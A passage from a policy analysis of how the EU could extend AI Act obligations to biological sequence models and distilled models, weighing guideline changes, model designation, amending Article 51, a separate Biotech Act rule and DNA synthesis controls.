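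### Who could extend the rules, and how quickly?

In 2025 the Commission adopted the Guidelines less than three months after opening its consultation. The July 2026 amendment entered into force about eight months after it was proposed, which is fast for EU legislation. The original AI Act took more than three years.

| Change | Who decides | Realistic time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count biological sequences as "language" | Commission | A few months |
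| Accept generality within one field | Commission | A few months |
| Classify and designate one model | Commission | Months, mostly to gather evidence |
| Amend Article 51 | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months at best, perhaps years |
| Pass a separate law | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Similar, but perhaps sooner through the Biotech Act |

### Changing the Guidelines

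If the Commission counted protein and DNA sequences as language, the large version of ESM3 and the larger Evo 2 would meet the indicative criterion, but nearly all other biological models would still fall short because they were trained with too little compute. The change could also cover large chemistry models that represent molecules as strings of characters, although their providers could argue that the models are too narrow to count as general-purpose.

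A test of generality within one field would fit Article 3(63) better. Qureshi and colleagues propose it as one of several ways to revise the Guidelines, along with dropping the language requirement. Dropping the requirement would be cruder, because every model above 10^23 FLOP would then meet the criterion, including the weather and chess models that the Commission has expressly excluded. Providers of those models would have to rely on the exception for narrow models.

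A test of generality within one field would also apply outside biology. Microsoft's Aurora forecasts weather, waves and air pollution, so it might meet the test despite posing little danger. The Commission could limit the test to biology, but the obvious reason for doing so would be that biology is more hazardous, and Article 3(63) does not mention hazard.

Either change would bring a model only into the basic tier, so its provider would still not have to test whether the model could help someone design a pathogen.

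Hopkins nevertheless prefers general guidance to decisions about individual models. With guidance, developers would know how the law applies to a model before they release it, although the Court of Justice could still disagree with the guidance.

### Designating one model

The Commission could instead decide that a particular model, such as the large version of ESM3, meets the definition in Article 3(63), and then designate it as having systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues call designation the easiest short-term remedy, but also want the Commission to update the Guidelines. Designation is the only remedy that the Commission could adopt alone and that would impose safety duties.

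It would cover few harmless models, because the Commission would have to justify each decision. But it would miss many models, including narrow tools that predict how viruses escape immunity and perhaps models that non-profit institutes give away.

Designation also has the advantage that the provider could challenge the decision before the EU courts, whereas non-binding guidelines are much harder to challenge directly. A well-chosen case could therefore settle whether a model can be general within one field. If the Commission lost, developers and regulators would at least know that only new legislation could close the gap.

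### Amending Article 51

Qureshi and colleagues also propose changing Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. They consider this robust but slow. Of these changes within the AI Act, only this one could cover the narrow biological tools whose exclusion leaves the most serious hazard.

To extend coverage to the excluded models, legislators would have to change Articles 2, 3(65) and 55 as well as Article 51. Article 2 limits the Act to AI systems and general-purpose AI models, Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by the capabilities of general-purpose models, and Article 55 places the safety duties on their providers. Legislators would probably also need to rewrite Annex XIII, because several of its criteria, such as the number of parameters and business users, are poor guides to the danger of a small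 specialist tool.

If legislators defined this power loosely, a future Commission might use it for voice-cloning models, whose harms are real but quite different from those the safety duties address. Legislators could prevent this by limiting the power to risks of mass casualties or comparable harm. They would also have to decide whether the exemptions for research and non-commercial release still apply. Most of the tools that the Global Risk Index rates as most concerning are fully open source, and some probably come from academic groups.

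### A separate law for biological models or data

The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

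The number happens to match the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. But the Commission combines it with a requirement about output, which excludes biological models, whereas the US order combined it with a requirement about training data, which singled them out. The following table compares what the different rules would catch, assuming that the test of generality within one field has no minimum compute:

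| Model | Sequences count as language | Generality within one field | Amended Article 51 | US order of 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tool that predicts immune escape | No | No | Possible | Unlikely, because of its low compute |
| Evo 1 | No | Doubtful | Possible | No |
| ESM3, open | No | Doubtful | Possible | No |
| ESM3, large | Yes | Probably | Possible | Yes |
| Evo 2, 40B | Yes | Arguable | Possible | Yes |
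| Aurora (weather) | No | Possibly, by mistake | No | No |

The US order would not have covered Evo 1, although researchers used it in designing the first working AI-generated viral genomes. A lower threshold would cover it, but also many harmless protein models.

Legislators could instead regulate models based on their training data. In 2024, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and several co-authors proposed in *Science* that governments evaluate models before release if developers trained them on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reports their view that this need not hamper academic freedom. A rule about sensitive data could cover a small tool trained on data about dangerous viruses. It would also cover models for designing vaccines against those viruses, and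 it could miss a model whose users add the sensitive data after release.

No country appears to have adopted a binding rule in 2025 or 2026 that specifically requires developers to test biological models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the United States has no broad federal law on AI in biology. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous experiments on pathogens, including those planned with computer models. But it does not restrict purely computational work, including building models that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern.

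The Biotech Act is the most practical route to a separate EU law because Parliament and Council are already working on it. They could require developers to test models that have specified hazardous abilities, and define what the Commission may do after an alert. This would avoid stretching the meaning of "general-purpose", but would add a politically difficult subject to a proposal meant mainly to help industry.

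### Counting a teacher's compute, or testing the student

For small distilled models, the Commission could count the teacher's training compute as well as the student's. This would be a poor measure of what the student can do. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student is much better at mathematics than its size suggests, but even with the teacher's compute added, its total would be

(1.6 × 10^24) + (3.3 × 10^24) ≈ 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP

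That is still only half the systemic-risk threshold, whereas a much weaker model distilled from a larger teacher could exceed it. The rule would also have to deal with s1, which learned from only 1,000 answers by a Google model. Counting all of the Google model's training compute toward s1 would be absurd, but there is no accepted way to count a share of it.

Testing the student model directly makes more sense. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends that the US government first decide which outcomes matter most, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and then develop tests. The EU could use the same order for distilled models. A company would test a model before and after fine-tuning it, and would become a provider if a hazardous ability had increased by more than a set margin.

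The Commission could adopt this test through the Guidelines, since the one-third compute rule is only indicative. But Article 55 would still apply only if the modified model entered the systemic-risk tier, so the results would be most useful as evidence for designation. The test would also flag some useful products, such as Cisco's model for security teams, and could burden small developers who fine-tune models as a hobby. The Commission could limit the test to commercial releases and a few serious hazards.

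### The case against extending the rules

One objection is that new duties would slow academic science. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the research exemption protects academic work. The first point is convincing if the Commission designates few models, but the second is weaker because a laboratory may lose the exemption when it publishes a model's weights. Government-run evaluations, like those in the *Science* proposal, would answer the objection better because they would move much of the cost and specialist work away from universities. However, a government with too few evaluators could delay publication.

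A second objection is that broad rules would mostly catch harmless or useful models. A rule covering every biological tool that the Global Risk Index team found would include 87 tools for each one with the highest rating, although the team did not score most of them. Some of these tools would protect people. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes models that forecast epidemics, warn of outbreaks early and help allocate medical resources. This is a strong argument against regulating biological AI as a class, but a much weaker one against rules for particular abilities. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), where Hopkins works, wants narrow rules for models that could help create pathogens capable of causing a global mass-casualty event.

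Critics can also object that documentation does little for biosecurity. For example, a copyright policy for a DNA model would not protect anyone from a pandemic. The best reply is that general-purpose status lets the AI Office demand information about a model and makes designation possible. But unless the AI Office uses those powers, changing the Guidelines would add paperwork for developers and almost no protection.

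The strongest objection is that governments should control DNA synthesis instead. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and most people would need to order DNA or use a synthesiser to build a designed virus. Screening at that point works whichever model produced the design, including foreign models and open weights that people have already copied. It also leaves computational research unrestricted. Under a US policy of 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers that check both customers and sequences. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on model developers.

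Synthesis controls are probably a better first step than any of the changes to the Guidelines, but they have weaknesses. The US policy does not bind buyers without federal funding, and the EU's proposed controls are not yet law. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned that current screening tools might not detect new dangerous sequences designed by AI. Checks on customers could help when sequence screening fails, but the Biotech Act would require suppliers to make them only for listed products. The checks would therefore protect against dangerous designs that resemble no known pathogen only if the list and the Commission's guidance covered such designs. Testing the most capable design models would complement synthesis controls, because it could show what the screening tools need to detect.

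Synthesis controls also cannot replace rules for distilled language models, because an attacker can use harmful computer code without ordering DNA.
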